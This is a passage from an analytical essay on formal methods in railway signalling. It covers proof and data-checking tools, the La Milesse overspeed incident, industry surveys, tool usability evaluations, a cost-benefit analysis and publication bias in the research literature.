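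Several later tools add a second, independently built checker, so an error goes undetected only if both miss it. The railway software standard has less strict requirements for data checkers than for code generators because a faulty checker can miss a mistake in the software but cannot introduce one.

Data validation has spread further than program development in B. Alstom's version, DTVT, checked up to 50,000 spreadsheet cells against up to 200 rules in about ten minutes, on projects in Mexico, Toronto, São Paulo and Panama. Ter Beek and colleagues list other versions for General Electric and Thales and call the practice standard in railway projects worldwide. That claim is hard to verify, and it comes from a history co-written by an employee of CLEARSY, which builds such tools. But the appeal is understandable, because engineers can add a data checker to an existing process without rewriting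 the program, and it replaces work that people find tedious and do badly.

### A small group of users and specialists

The same names recur in these projects. RATP is the leading operator, and Siemens and Alstom are the main suppliers of B software. CLEARSY sells Atelier B, worked on OVADO and DTVT, and built system models for New York. Systerel and Prover Technology supply the provers for interlockings. Bonvoisin names CLEARSY, Systerel, Prover Technology and SafeRiver as RATP's partners. The ProB work at Siemens and Alstom involved the same university researcher, Michael Leuschel.

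The railway record consists partly of repeated successes by a few teams. Twenty successes by one group are less informative than twenty by separate groups, because all twenty may reflect that group's unusual skill. But the market is no longer only French, as the work in Sweden, Norway and North America shows, and hiring a specialist firm is a normal way for companies to use a difficult technique.

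Other industries have not taken up B for developing programs in the way railways have. Ter Beek and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about the method, acknowledge that its industrial use outside railways has recently declined. They mention the expertise it requires and the cost of proving every obligation.

### Correct code for an unsafe algorithm

Alstom's proof of the Urbalis 400 zone controller established that the code did what its specification said. It did not establish that trains would be safe if the code did that. Suppose the specification tells the controller to take each train's reported front position, add 5 metres for measurement error, and treat the result as the furthest point the train could have reached:

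furthest = reported + 5

A programmer implements this exactly and proves the code correct. A train travelling at 20 metres per second then reports a position of 1,000 metres, and the message takes two seconds to arrive. The controller calculates 1,005 metres, but the train is already at about 1,040. Another train could receive permission to enter the 35 metres in between. The algorithm is unsafe because whoever wrote it forgot that trains keep moving while messages travel. The code has no bug, and the sensor was accurate, unlike the one in the Line 14 example.

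To find such a mistake, the model has to include the actual train as well as the program's idea of it. CLEARSY, Alstom and the University of Düsseldorf built models of this kind for the zone controller in Event-B, an extension of B for describing entire systems. Event-B models are not meant to be turned into code. They contain variables for the real positions of trains and events for their movement, alongside the variables that the software calculates. In the example, the engineers would have to prove:

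actual front ≤ furthest

The proof fails if the model allows the train to move before the message arrives, unless the algorithm also adds the distance the train can cover during the delay. With a maximum speed of 20 metres per second and a maximum delay of two seconds, that distance is 40 metres, and the furthest point becomes 1,045 metres. But the proof now also depends on these two limits, and the engineers have to make sure the real system stays within them.

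Making assumptions explicit is probably the main benefit of this work. In New York, CLEARSY modelled the CBTC system of the Flushing Line to prove that trains would not collide, exceed their speed limits or run over unlocked points. In the process, it identified critical assumptions about how the subsystems behaved and what information they exchanged, and passed these on to the people responsible. It was able to reuse large parts of the models for a second New York project with a different interlocking.

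RATP ordered a similar study in 2016 for Octys, its CBTC system with interchangeable parts, in which one supplier's on-board computer can work with another's trackside equipment. This keeps RATP from depending on one company, but Bonvoisin writes that the generic design and questions of industrial ownership made it very difficult to guarantee a complete safety argument. According to ter Beek and colleagues, translating the informal argument into Event-B often revealed gaps or unstated assumptions. The proofs then helped identify the smallest set of assumptions from which the safety properties followed.

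Bonvoisin wrote in 2016 that RATP could almost regard safety-critical software as mastered, but that "this is, by far, not the case for the system level". RATP's goal, which he called its Grail, was a complete formal demonstration that a CBTC system is safe. RATP would use Event-B to derive each subsystem's requirements from the hazards, and PERF to prove that each program met its requirements. He expected RATP to reach this goal in the medium term, although many technical problems remained. The 2026 history describes the Octys study but no such complete demonstration.

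### The wrong speed at La Milesse

On 22 December 2019, a high-speed train from Paris to Rennes was approaching La Milesse, near Le Mans, when another train stopped ahead. Signallers diverted the high-speed train to the neighbouring track to avoid a delay. The points there were safe for 100 km/h, but the cab display showed a limit of 170 km/h, and the driver crossed them at 165 km/h. Nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged. BEA-TT's official report, *Rapport d'enquête technique sur la survitesse d'un TGV à La Milesse* (2021), traces the wrong limit to a typing error.

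An employee of the signalling supplier, now called Hitachi Rail STS, spent a month copying data from paper plans into a file and entered 170 instead of 100 for this crossing. Two people then checked the file against the plans. One of them told investigators that points on high-speed lines "are all at 170". That was the usual value, but the line also had slower points for freight trains. Another checker had found and corrected the same mistake at a different location, but the supplier had no procedure for sharing such discoveries, so his colleagues did not learn of it.

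In two further checks, a subcontractor compared the next version of the data with the file, and automatic tests compared the compiled result with the subcontractor's version. Both comparisons succeeded because all the versions contained the same value, 170. Everyone after the first check had treated the file as correct. The standards also required a separate, exhaustive validation of the signalling parameters, but the supplier did not carry it out for this speed, and the independent assessor did not notice. The error was in the system when the line opened in July 2017 but remained harmless for two and a half years, probably because no train using ETCS had taken that crossing before.

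The generic program at La Milesse correctly displayed the number in its table, but that number was wrong. The error was therefore not a failure of formal proof, and proving the program would have made no difference. The signalling was subject to SIL 4, which BEA-TT translates into at most one dangerous event in 114,000 years, yet the wrong number was in the table from the first day. That failure rate does not protect against such a mistake if people skip the checks that SIL 4 requires.

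Among its areas for recommendations, BEA-TT lists the use of formal methods to validate parameter files. Whether they would have caught this error depends on the rule. A formal comparison of the final data with the typed file would have succeeded, just as the automatic tests did. So would a rule that every limit must be one of the values used on the line, because 170 was one of them. A better rule would compare the speed with the physical type of the points:

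speed over the points ≤ speed permitted for that type

For this crossing the rule becomes 170 ≤ 100, which is false, and a tool such as OVADO would report it. But this works only if the type of the points comes from a source other than the person who typed the speed. If that person assumes that all points on high-speed lines are alike and also enters the fast type, the rule becomes 170 ≤ 170, which is true, and the tool would not report the error.

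Ter Beek and colleagues see La Milesse as part of a pattern in which failures expose gaps in checking and formal methods become the preferred solution. The recommendation partly supports them, but BEA-TT also called for changes to how the supplier produced its signalling data, how assessors worked and how people shared early warnings. Two of the failures it identified, the missing validation and the unshared discovery, were organisational, and a prover alone would not have corrected them.

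Checking stored data before a line opens also can't cover everything that happens to the data later. On 20 October 2017, four trains ran on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales while the signalling system was not sending them temporary speed restrictions. RAIB (2019), Britain's rail accident investigator, reports that one of them approached a level crossing at 80 km/h instead of 30, too fast to give road users adequate warning. Temporary restrictions start and end while a line is in use, so engineers would also have to show that the system keeps the current ones and sends them to every train.

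## What railway practitioners report about use, tools and skills

Published projects show what particular teams achieved, but not how many railway engineers use formal methods or what deters the others. Two research projects asked people in the industry about this in 2017 and 2018. Both belonged to Shift2Rail, an EU initiative that counted on formal methods to make signalling systems cheaper and quicker to deliver.

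One of them, ASTRail, gave a five-minute questionnaire to participants in RSSRail 2017, a conference for academics and practitioners interested in applying formal methods to railways. Basile, ter Beek and colleagues (2018) published the results in *On the Industrial Uptake of Formal Methods in the Railway Domain*. The other project, X2Rail-2, sent out two questionnaires. Ter Beek, Borälv and colleagues later combined the answers from all three questionnaires in *Adopting Formal Methods in an Industrial Setting*.

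| | ASTRail | X2Rail-2, small | X2Rail-2, large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People asked | Conference participants, number not published | 22 | 500 |
| Replies | 44 | 17 (77%) | 86 (17%) |
| Where they worked | 50% universities and research, 48% railway companies, 2% aerospace and defence | One third suppliers, one third research, one quarter infrastructure managers | 38% infrastructure managers, 28% engineering firms, 16% suppliers, 5% research, 5% safety assessment |
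| Experience | 39% had over ten years in railways, 52% over ten years in formal methods | On average 10 years in signalling, 9 in formal methods | On average 20 years in signalling |

The ASTRail group knew formal methods better than it knew railways. The large X2Rail-2 group looks much more like the people who order and build signalling, but its published results are the least detailed. The survey had no question about which tools people used. Ter Beek, Borälv and colleagues report only that "more than half" had used formal methods, "directly or indirectly".

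### Interlockings and early design work

In the ASTRail survey, 61 per cent of respondents had applied formal methods to interlockings. Automatic train protection and control came next with 41.5 per cent, followed by ETCS and CBTC with 39 per cent each. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Interlockings also came first in the small X2Rail-2 survey, followed by on-board software. This agrees with the market described in the previous section, where specialist firms mostly sell proofs of interlockings.

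These are percentages of people, not of signalling systems. An engineer who helped to prove one interlocking in 1999 and has tested thirty others since counts the same as a colleague who runs a prover every week. ASTRail also asked what respondents "or their teams" had done, so five colleagues could all have reported the same project.

Both projects asked at which stage of development people had used formal methods, but they divided the work differently:

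| ASTRail | Share | X2Rail-2, small | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | 73.8% | Software requirements | 69% |
| Formal verification | 73.8% | Design | 63% |
| Analysis of specifications | 50% | Design verification | 50% |
| Simulation | 40.5% | Coding | 38% |
| Testing | 31% | System-level requirements | 31% |
| Code generation | 31% | Code verification | 25% |
| Static analysis of code | 7.1% | Safety assessment | 19% |

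These figures come from small numbers of people. The percentages in the right-hand column are consistent with 16 respondents, so 69 per cent would be eleven people and 25 per cent would be four.

Most of the reported use was in specification and design. The showcase proofs in Paris were about the program itself, but only a quarter of the small X2Rail-2 group had used formal methods to verify code. A respondent who model-checked an early design and then had the software written and tested conventionally would still be counted under "formal verification". The 73.8 per cent figure therefore includes work that gives much weaker assurance about the running system than the showcase projects did.

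### Forty tools and a loose idea of "formal"

ASTRail's respondents named about 40 tools. The B family, which includes Atelier B and ProB, was clearly ahead in both the academic and the industrial half of the group. Few people used any of the others. Apart from B, the two halves had only four entries in common: the Matlab tools (including Simulink), SCADE, Petri nets and Monte Carlo simulation. Academics named many model checkers that nobody from industry mentioned. Basile and colleagues suggest that companies often bring in academics for advanced verification, which would explain why the academics knew more tools.

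Monte Carlo simulation isn't a formal method. It runs a model many times with random inputs and counts the outcomes, so it can miss a rare case, as a test can. Its presence on the list reflects a larger problem, which is that none of the questionnaires defined a formal method or a formal tool. Ter Beek, Borälv and colleagues call the industry's understanding of the term "rather liberal" and admit that they had to weaken the usual definitions to fit the answers.

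This makes it hard to say what "more than half had used formal methods" means. RATP classified SCADE as semi-formal when suppliers offered it instead of B, but a supplier's engineer could have counted the same SCADE project as use of a formal method in the survey. The word "indirectly" broadens the claim further, because an infrastructure manager who bought an interlocking that somebody else had proved could reasonably have answered yes.

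The lists also depend on who happened to answer the surveys. SafeCap received only one mention across the ASTRail and small X2Rail-2 surveys, although British projects were using it commercially a few years later. UPPAAL, a model checker for timed systems that is popular in railway research papers, also received only one.

### Who answered, and who did not

Three of ASTRail's 44 respondents (7 per cent) had no experience of industrial projects with formal methods, so Basile and colleagues treated them as outliers and discarded their later answers. This had little effect on the percentages. The 61 per cent for interlockings matches 25 of 41 people, and would fall to 57 per cent if the three were put back and none of them had worked on interlockings. The three also seem to have been left in for some questions, since the published percentages for the most wanted tool features match all 44 respondents.

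Removing people who have not taken up formal methods as outliers is more of a concern than the number removed. A survey about industrial uptake needs their answers as much as those of users, because they know best why they decided against it. There were hardly any of them to ask at a conference on the subject. The remaining figures describe people who already use formal methods, so 61 per cent is the share of those users who have worked on interlockings, not the share of interlockings that anyone has checked formally.

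Basile and colleagues also give a margin of error of 10.5 percentage points at a confidence level of 85 per cent. They assumed that 1,000 people apply formal methods in railways. The usual formula for a sample of n people from a population of N is:

margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1))

Here p is the share being estimated, set to 0.5 as the worst case, and z depends on the confidence level. For 85 per cent, z is 1.44, and the margin is 1.44 × 0.075 × 0.978, or about 10.6 points. At the more common 95 per cent level, z is 1.96 and the margin is 14.5 points. The guess of 1,000 for the population size has little effect, since an infinite population would raise that margin only to 14.8 points.

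But the formula is valid only if everyone in the population had the same chance of being in the sample. Suppose 30 per cent of all users work with B, and B users are three times as likely as others to attend the conference. Then B users make up 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or 56 per cent, of the audience. The survey would overstate B's share by 26 points, far outside the stated margin, and surveying a larger audience with the same attendance pattern would not reduce the error.

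The bias can also make formal methods look less widely used than they are. Basile and colleagues point out that some important industrial uses may be confidential and that the people who work on them may stay away from such conferences. A supplier that regards its proof tools as a commercial advantage has little reason to fill in a questionnaire.

With the large X2Rail-2 survey the uncertainty can be worked out, because the number of invitations is known. "More than half" of 86 means at least 44 people. Nothing is known about the 414 who did not reply, so the share of users among all 500 depends on what one assumes about them:

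| Users among the 414 who did not reply | Users among all 500 invited |
| --- | --- |
| None | 8.8% |
| 10% | 17.1% |
| 25% | 29.5% |
| 51%, as among those who replied | 51.2% |
| All | 91.6% |

The share who use formal methods could be as low as 8.8% (44 of 500) or as high as 91.6% (458 of 500), though neither extreme is likely. People with no interest in formal methods probably deleted the invitation more often than people who use them, which would put the true share below half. Nobody has published a follow-up of the non-respondents that could show how far below.

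Even these bounds apply only to the people X2Rail-2 invited, and Ter Beek, Borälv and colleagues do not explain how the project chose them. The small survey has the same weakness. Seventeen of the 22 people invited replied, which leaves little room for error about that group. But most of the respondents already had experience of projects with formal methods, so the project had probably approached people it knew to be involved.

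Readers can also easily count the same evidence more than once. Rizopoulos, Olsson and colleagues, in *Research Directions Regarding the Adoption of Formal Methods in the Railway Signaling*, reviewed the few publications on adoption in 2020 and noticed "a cohesion in the results". Two of those publications, the ASTRail paper and the paper that combined ASTRail with X2Rail-2, included the same 44 people. A third, *Survey on Formal Methods and Tools in Railways* by Ferrari, ter Beek and colleagues, also included them.

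The figures on practitioners are at least eight years old, and no newer questionnaire seems to have updated them. In their 2026 history, ter Beek and colleagues cite only the Shift2Rail questionnaires as surveys of railway stakeholders. The more recent *Formal Methods for Railway Systems* by Basile, ter Beek and colleagues, written partly by staff at Alstom, surveys research and technology transfer projects rather than practitioners.

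### What people want from a tool

Respondents to the ASTRail survey could choose, from a list of seven, up to three functions that a tool should have. Of these respondents, 86.4 per cent chose formal verification and 72.7 per cent chose modelling. About 30 per cent chose simulation and about 27 per cent chose traceability, the ability to link each requirement to the design, code and tests that fulfil it. X2Rail-2's respondents also wanted verification most.

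For qualities, respondents could choose up to five out of sixteen:

| Quality | Share of ASTRail respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Maturity (stable and ready for industry) | 75% |
| Easy for a railway software developer to learn | 45.5% |
| Good documentation | 43.2% |
| Easy to fit into the CENELEC process | 36.4% |
| Low cost | 13.6% |

If everyone had ticked five boxes at random, about 31 per cent would have chosen each quality. Maturity scored far above that, but fit with the process prescribed by the European CENELEC standards scored only slightly above it. The combined results from all three questionnaires also put CENELEC fit at the top, along with maturity and ease of learning, so the evidence that it matters does not come from the ASTRail figure alone.

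The low score for cost is harder to interpret. Basile and colleagues conclude that industry is willing to pay for tools that reduce the cost of the whole process. They may be right, but half of their respondents were academics, who rarely pay commercial prices, and most of the rest had worked for organisations that had already decided to spend the money. The small X2Rail-2 survey gave different results on cost.

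The engineers were asked what a tool needs, but their answers are often used as a list of barriers to adoption. The answers do not show whether existing tools lack what engineers want. Finding that out requires examining the tools.

### The 2021 tool evaluation

Ferrari, Mazzanti and colleagues (2021) evaluated 13 tools in *Systematic Evaluation and Usability Analysis of Formal Tools for Railway System Design*. Three academics from the ASTRail project read the documentation, tried out small models and rated each tool on 33 features. They then challenged one another's ratings in meetings over several months.

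The assessors rated 12 of the 13 tools as mature and concluded that immaturity was a "false barrier". They saw poor support for the development process as the main obstacle. Only Simulink could trace requirements, and only Atelier B let several people work on the same model. None of the tools was fully certified under the CENELEC standards, although Simulink had partial support for certification. The assessors found evidence of use in developing a railway product under those standards for only three tools: Simulink, Atelier B and ProB.

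Traceability matters a great deal to suppliers. Suppose a customer changes requirement 212, which says how long points must stay locked after a train has passed. The supplier has to show the assessor every part of the design that depends on the locking time and every check that covers it. If the proof tool can't link its results to requirement 212, an engineer must keep the links by hand in a separate document and repeat the work after every change. This may take two days, even if the computer completes the proof in two minutes.

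The finding that the tools are mature is less secure, because the team had chosen most of the 13 tools for being among the most mature in an earlier comparison. A tool counted as mature if it was a stable product with a long history of versions, and its rating for industrial use depended on information from its own website. A signalling engineer who asks for maturity may mean something stricter, such as a supplier that will still support the tool in twenty years. Ter Beek, Borälv and colleagues acknowledge that the questionnaires did not define maturity.

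The selection of tools also affects the finding on process integration. The 13 tools evaluated did not include SCADE, which does have CENELEC certification, or the commercial interlocking checkers from Prover Technology and Systerel, which let signalling engineers avoid much of the mathematics. The evaluation shows that most of the tools researchers favour fit badly into a supplier's process, but companies that sell to railways may already have solved much of that problem.

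### Usability, judged from a demonstration

Nine practitioners from one railway supplier judged the usability of seven of the tools. They had no experience with formal methods and did not use the tools themselves. In a three-hour meeting, the academics demonstrated each tool for 15 minutes on a train-spacing system that the audience already knew. The practitioners then filled in a standard questionnaire of ten statements, such as "I thought the tool was easy to use". Its scores run from 0 to 100, where 39 means poor, 52 means OK and 73 means good.

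| Tool | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Simulink | 76.4 |
| ProB | 62.2 |
| UPPAAL | 61.7 |
| UMC | 57.2 |
| SPIN | 56.9 |
| Atelier B | 45.6 |
| nuXmv | 36.7 |

The average usability score is 56.7, and Ferrari and colleagues conclude that usability is acceptable and may not be a strong barrier. But the scores vary widely, and without Simulink the average drops to 53.4, barely above "OK". The team also left out five tools it considered too mathematically demanding for this audience, so the average is weak evidence of how usable the difficult tools are.

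Atelier B was the only demanding tool that the team kept, because of its record in railways. It is the tool behind Line 14 and the reputation of formal proof in railways, yet practitioners scored it below OK, and only nuXmv scored lower. nuXmv is a successor of NuSMV, the model checker that researchers had tried on British interlocking data.

Simulink was the easiest tool to use and the only one that could trace requirements, and many engineers already knew it. But it is strongest at modelling and simulation. In their literature review, Ferrari, ter Beek and colleagues found that people had rarely used its verification component on whole large systems rather than parts of them. A company that chooses the tool that best fits its habits may therefore end up with one that proves relatively little.

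### Who does the proving

Ferrari and colleagues defend their unusual test by arguing that railway engineers need not become experts in formal methods. A specialist can operate the prover while the engineers learn enough to understand the model and the results. A short demonstration is a fair test of that role, but fifteen minutes gives engineers little time to find out whether a tool is confusing.

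This division of labour already exists. In the industrial papers on NuSMV that ASTRail reviewed, formal methods experts rather than railway staff had built the models and run the verification. Outside specialists also modelled the system in New York and adapted ProB for Siemens.

RATP's own engineers learned to carry out proofs, so an operator can build the skills. But RATP had decades of experience and a steady supply of metro lines to work on. An infrastructure manager that renews one signalling system every ten years would struggle to keep such a team busy.

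Rizopoulos and colleagues offer a manager's perspective from the Stockholm commuter train operator MTR Pendeltågen, one of their affiliations. They describe adoption as incomplete and write that organisations hesitate to invest. They found very few studies of how companies adopt formal methods. In one of these, Huhn and Milius examined a level crossing controller and named human expertise and perceived effort as two of the most critical barriers.

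The best-documented case in their review is the signalling division of General Electric Transportation Systems. It worked with academics to introduce Stateflow, a tool in the Matlab family that describes a program as states and transitions. It helped that staff already used Matlab, that a long development period left time to experiment, that the division was under pressure to comply with the CENELEC standards, and that customers asked for rigorous specifications. Even then, the division adopted the tool project by project. A later account from the same company recommended starting with less formal tasks and moving on to harder ones.

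General Electric chose a tool that its engineers already partly knew and that changed their process gradually. That choice supports the 2021 finding that fit with existing work matters more than polish or maturity. The case doesn't show that skills are unimportant, since the company needed academic partners and plenty of time.

Reports on how long training takes also conflict. Ferrari and colleagues mention that Amazon engineers with no background in formal tools learned TLA+, a specification language, in a few weeks, and that there are similar reports about B. But writing a model is a different skill from finishing the proofs that an automatic prover leaves open. Ferrari and colleagues call for better studies of whether formal methods are really so difficult to learn.

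### Does it pay?

In 2020 Garavel and colleagues surveyed 130 prominent experts on the past, present and future of formal methods in research, industry and education. The experts came from the formal methods community, and the survey was not about railways. Advocates can cite it as evidence that formal methods repay the investment, but it records opinions, and nobody has published a supplier's accounts that could be used to check them.

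The closest thing to a financial account is a cost-benefit analysis from 4SECURail, another Shift2Rail project. Belli, Fantechi and colleagues write in *The 4SECURail case study on rigorous standard interface specifications* that they know of no other full analysis of this kind for railways. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the European Commission's summary of the project, the team identified the main categories of cost and benefit with help from a June 2020 expert workshop that also involved X2Rail-2.

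The case concerns radio block centres, the trackside computers that send movement authorities to trains under ETCS. When a train leaves one centre's area, that centre must exchange messages with the next to hand the train over. If the standard for these messages is ambiguous, centres from two suppliers may not work together. The project modelled part of this communication in about 53 successive versions and used three formal tools to look for errors.

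The analysis is about whether an infrastructure manager would benefit from writing such specifications formally before inviting tenders. In the model, the manager pays for one senior and two junior specialists. It pays again for training and software licences every five years, because the junior staff are assumed to leave and new people have to learn. In return, suppliers develop the software more quickly and are assumed to pass on all their savings as lower prices.

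Belli and colleagues assumed a saving of 20 per cent on the first development, worth €21,000 a year. This is far less than the manager's yearly costs, which rise from about €80,000 to about €161,000, so savings on later change requests have to cover the rest. They tried savings of 20, 30 and 40 per cent on these requests and found that the scheme broke even at 40 per cent. Their headline results, which assume 40 per cent, are a net present value (the total gain after discounting later years) of €50,917 over 15 years and a return of 17.9 per cent.

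The other cases can be calculated from the published cash flows. At 40 per cent, the undiscounted gain after 15 years is €85,122. Each percentage point below that reduces the gain by €2,880 a year from the second year, or €40,320 over the whole period.

| Saving on change requests | Yearly saving from year 2 | Balance after 15 years, undiscounted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | €162,600 | €85,000 gain |
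| 30% | €133,800 | €318,000 loss |
| 20% | €105,000 | €721,000 loss |

The gain disappears at a saving of just under 38 per cent. The analysis therefore shows how large the savings would have to be for formal specification to pay, and reports the profit at that level, but it doesn't show that formal specification does pay. The threshold is still useful because managers can compare it with experience. RATP's saving of roughly 25 per cent from retrospective proof is well below it, although that figure is for validation work, not the price of software.

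A second calculation, which includes passengers, gives a much better result, with benefits 5.05 times the costs and a net present value of about €7 million. In the model, from the second year on, formal specification avoids delays that would take up €562,600 worth of passengers' time a year, which is 71 per cent of all benefits. It also avoids €65,400 a year in penalties.

The model's penalty for a cancelled train is €120, and one of the two Italian lines in the study has 109 trains a day. Cancelling all of them for a day would cost €13,080, which is exactly the first year's figure, and five such days would cost €65,400. The calculation therefore seems to assume that better specifications prevent one whole day of disruption in the first year and five in every later year. But Belli and colleagues describe disruptions caused by ambiguous specifications as very rare, at 0.1 per cent of all cases.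 If five a year were 0.1 per cent, there would be 5,000 cases a year, and the paper doesn't explain how the two figures fit together.

The team used the lower end of its estimates for the value of each disruption, and it acknowledges that the limited basis for its inputs undermines any attempt to generalise. It also notes that the literature mostly describes the benefits of formal methods in words rather than figures. Suppliers treat their development costs as confidential, so the team had to fill the gaps with assumptions from its partners' experience.

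## What the published record leaves out

Suppliers keep their accounts confidential and few engineers answered the questionnaires, so anyone judging formal methods in railways has to rely mostly on published papers. *Formal Methods in Railways* (2023), a mapping study by Ferrari and ter Beek, classifies 328 of these papers, dated 1989 to 2020, by technique, type of railway system and kind of evidence. A mapping study describes what researchers in a field have worked on but doesn't assess whether their methods succeed.

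### From 4,346 search results to 328 papers

Ferrari and ter Beek searched four databases for papers that combined a term such as "model checking" with one such as "interlocking", which gave 4,346 results. They ruled out all but 724 from the titles and abstracts. After reading those in full and following up references in the best ones, they kept 328. They accepted only peer-reviewed work in English and excluded books and anything of four pages or fewer. They also graded each paper on ten questions, such as whether it described its research method clearly, and required a score above six out of ten.

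These rules are sensible for reviewing research, but they exclude talks and short magazine articles. An engineer whose project went badly is probably more likely to mention it there than in a full research paper. The rules would also exclude the naval laboratory report by Craigen and colleagues, the fullest account of SACEM, because it did not appear in a journal or at a conference.

The 328 papers contain the following kinds of evidence:

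| Research method | Papers | What it involves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Example | 134 (41%) | Researchers demonstrate a technique on a case they have chosen |
| Experience report | 126 (38%) | People describe using a technique on a real problem |
| Between these two | 44 (13%) | |
| Discussion | 8 (2.4%) | Opinion |
| Case study | 5 (1.5%) | Researchers investigate a real project with set questions and several sources of evidence |
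| Other or unclear | 11 (3%) | |
| Controlled experiment | 0 | Researchers compare groups under controlled conditions |

Examples and experience reports are weak evidence of success rates. A researcher who needs an example can pick another if the tool can't handle the first. Experience reports concern real problems, but the people involved write them afterwards, mostly about projects that got far enough to be worth describing.

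Ferrari and ter Beek count 79 papers (24 per cent) as industrial, but only 18 papers document the development of a railway product, and four more are borderline. In 222 papers, researchers studied an industrial problem in the laboratory. Interlocking is the subject of 130 papers, about two fifths of the total, and of a similar share of the industrial papers.

Ferrari and ter Beek want researchers to turn experience reports into proper case studies and examples into laboratory experiments, and they suggest using students as subjects. An instructor could, for instance, plant ten errors in an interlocking table, have half the class look for them with a model checker and the other half by reading and testing, and compare the results. Students working on a small table don't represent a supplier's engineers well, but the experiment would still be more of a comparison than anything in the 328 papers.

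They also admit that they could not fully correct for publication bias, which arises because people report successes more often than failures. They argue that strong industry participation and conferences for practitioners reduce it. This is doubtful, because a company that has given up on formal methods has little reason to send anyone to a conference about them.

The number of industrial papers fell after a peak in 2015 and 2016, although the total kept growing. Ferrari and ter Beek find this worrying and suggest that companies may have lost interest or that academics have moved on to techniques that industry cannot use yet. They also mention that some methods may have become so established that nobody writes research papers about them. The commercial interlocking checks in Britain and France make it plausible that this explains at least part of the decline. If so, a rise or fall in the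 number of papers is a poor measure of changes in industrial use.

### The same projects in every survey

Surveys of industrial use cover fewer projects in more detail. Three appear repeatedly in the literature: a 1993 survey by Craigen and colleagues, a 2009 survey by Woodcock, Larsen and colleagues in *Verification and Formal Methods*, and a later report by Garavel and Graf.

| Survey | Projects | How the authors chose them | Railway projects |
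| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Craigen and colleagues | 12 | As representative, in their judgement, of some 60 projects | SACEM |
| Woodcock and colleagues | 62, eight of them in detail | From the literature, mailing lists and personal experience | 16 in transport; one of the eight on railway signalling |
| Garavel and Graf | 30 | As success stories, one for each year from 1982 to 2011 | Many |

Craigen and colleagues disclosed that all three were experts in formal methods with, to differing extents, "vested interests in the technology", so they appointed a committee to review their drafts. They called their approach "common sense" rather than social science. For each project, they rated the role of formal methods as positive, neutral or negative compared with the organisation's usual practice.

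The four projects that needed a regulator's approval, including SACEM, received no negative ratings. But all four were marked "not available or not applicable" for the cost of the product and the time to market, where a formal method is most likely to do badly. At the Darlington nuclear power station in Canada, the verification cost about $4 million and may have delayed the licence by two to three months, which at $20 million in interest per month would have cost another $40 million to $60 million. The formal work did help to get the shutdown software approved, and the owner may have thought it worth the money, but the ratings do not show the possible loss from the delay.

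Woodcock and three colleagues surveyed 62 projects and got their information on 56 of them from people who had taken part. *Industrial Practice in Formal Methods*, a short paper on the same survey by Bicarregui, Fitzgerald and colleagues, reports that quality was better than with other techniques in 92 per cent of the projects and worse in none. It also warns that the sample may be biased towards their closest contacts and does not support general conclusions.

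The overall effect on cost in their survey depends heavily on the projects for which respondents gave no answer. Respondents reported an effect on cost for only half of the 62 projects, and they reported lower costs five times as often as higher ones. If costs changed in all 31 of those projects, they fell in about 26 and rose in five. If costs also rose in all 31 of the other projects, they rose in 36 overall and fell in 26. That assumption is extreme, but the survey data can't rule it out. Three quarters of respondents said they would use similar methods again, yet Bicarregui and colleagues found very few published reports of a second use.

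Garavel and Graf made it a rule to list one success per year, so their list would look the same whether 1% or 90% of each year's projects had succeeded.

The same railway projects recur in surveys and histories of formal methods. A 1996 survey by Clarke, Wing and colleagues took its railway case from Craigen and colleagues. Ferrari and ter Beek open their mapping study with Line 14 and the Roissy shuttle, and ter Beek and colleagues end their 2026 history with a list that includes SACEM, Line 14, the Roissy shuttle and the Canarsie Line. Someone who reads about SACEM in four surveys may mistake repeated accounts of one project for additional evidence.

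Warnings also get lost when studies are cited. Ferrari and ter Beek cite the survey of 62 projects as having recognised transport as a primary field for formal methods. Transport was the largest group, with 16 projects, but the survey's compilers had warned against drawing general conclusions.

The papers also come from a limited number of authors. In *Formal Methods and Tools in Railways*, slides for a colloquium in Denmark, ter Beek (2026) counts 21 papers by Anne Haxthausen among the 328. She also co-wrote the 2026 history, so it is not an outsider's check on the papers, though there is nothing improper about a researcher helping to write the history of her field.

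Some authors choose cases to persuade readers. Ter Beek et al. state in *Formal Methods in Industry*, a survey based on testimonies from industrial users, that they are making a case for the importance of formal methods. That is a legitimate aim, but people who are making a case don't usually include testimony against it.

### The missing failures

The twelve cases in the 1993 survey include one clear failure, though not on a railway. At Hewlett-Packard, a formal methods group and a developer specified a database for patient-monitoring instruments, mainly to bring the method into the company. The transfer failed because speed to market mattered most and the company could already achieve high quality by other means. No patient was harmed and no proof turned out to be wrong, so few people outside the company would have heard of the failure without the survey.

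Ter Beek and colleagues write that they know of no literature about a railway project that substantially failed in its use of formal methods. But they infer that there were failures, because papers often mention difficulties, industry has adopted the methods only incompletely, and some pilot projects stopped without any visible effect. They add that an outsider can hardly tell whether a company ignored a pilot's results or quietly built some of them into its process.

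Smaller setbacks do get published, but usually in accounts that end well. A survey that praises SACEM also reports that engineers gave up part of the proof on KVS, the project that followed it. Atelier B's trouble with the San Juan data is on record because researchers used ProB to solve the problem and wrote about it, and there might have been no paper if nobody had solved it.

According to ter Beek and colleagues, mergers ended some uses of formal methods. As a few large manufacturers absorbed many small national ones, they often imposed a uniform development process and dropped the smaller companies' practices. Ter Beek and colleagues stress that this is their personal experience and that no literature documents it. A published success can therefore remain in the surveys long after the company has stopped using the method, although stopping for this reason doesn't show that the method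 was bad.

### Successes that nobody publishes

Confidentiality hides successes as well. Ter Beek and colleagues insist that many industrial successes are never published, and give the example of SafeProver, a model checker certified for SIL 4. Its developers report using it successfully to verify a CBTC system for General Electric's former transportation business and a SACEM speed control system for RATP. *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods* says that, in industry generally, companies that build safety- or security-critical systems routinely use their own formal tools without publishing much about them, and that some of this work goes unrecognised because the techniques now have other names.

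Failures seem more likely to go unreported than successes, though nobody has measured this. Several parties usually want to publicise a success, such as the tool vendor, the academic partner and the engineers, but hardly anyone gains by publicising a failure. Still, a supplier may well want to hide a technique that gives it an advantage. If companies kept successes secret more often than failures, the literature would make formal methods look less successful than they are.

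### How publication changes the success rate

Suppose that 100 railway projects try formal proof, half of them succeed, and their teams publish 40 per cent of the successes and 2 per cent of the failures. Nobody knows the real publication rates, but at these rates the literature would contain 20 successes and one failure. A reader who counted papers would find a success rate of 20/21, or 95 per cent.

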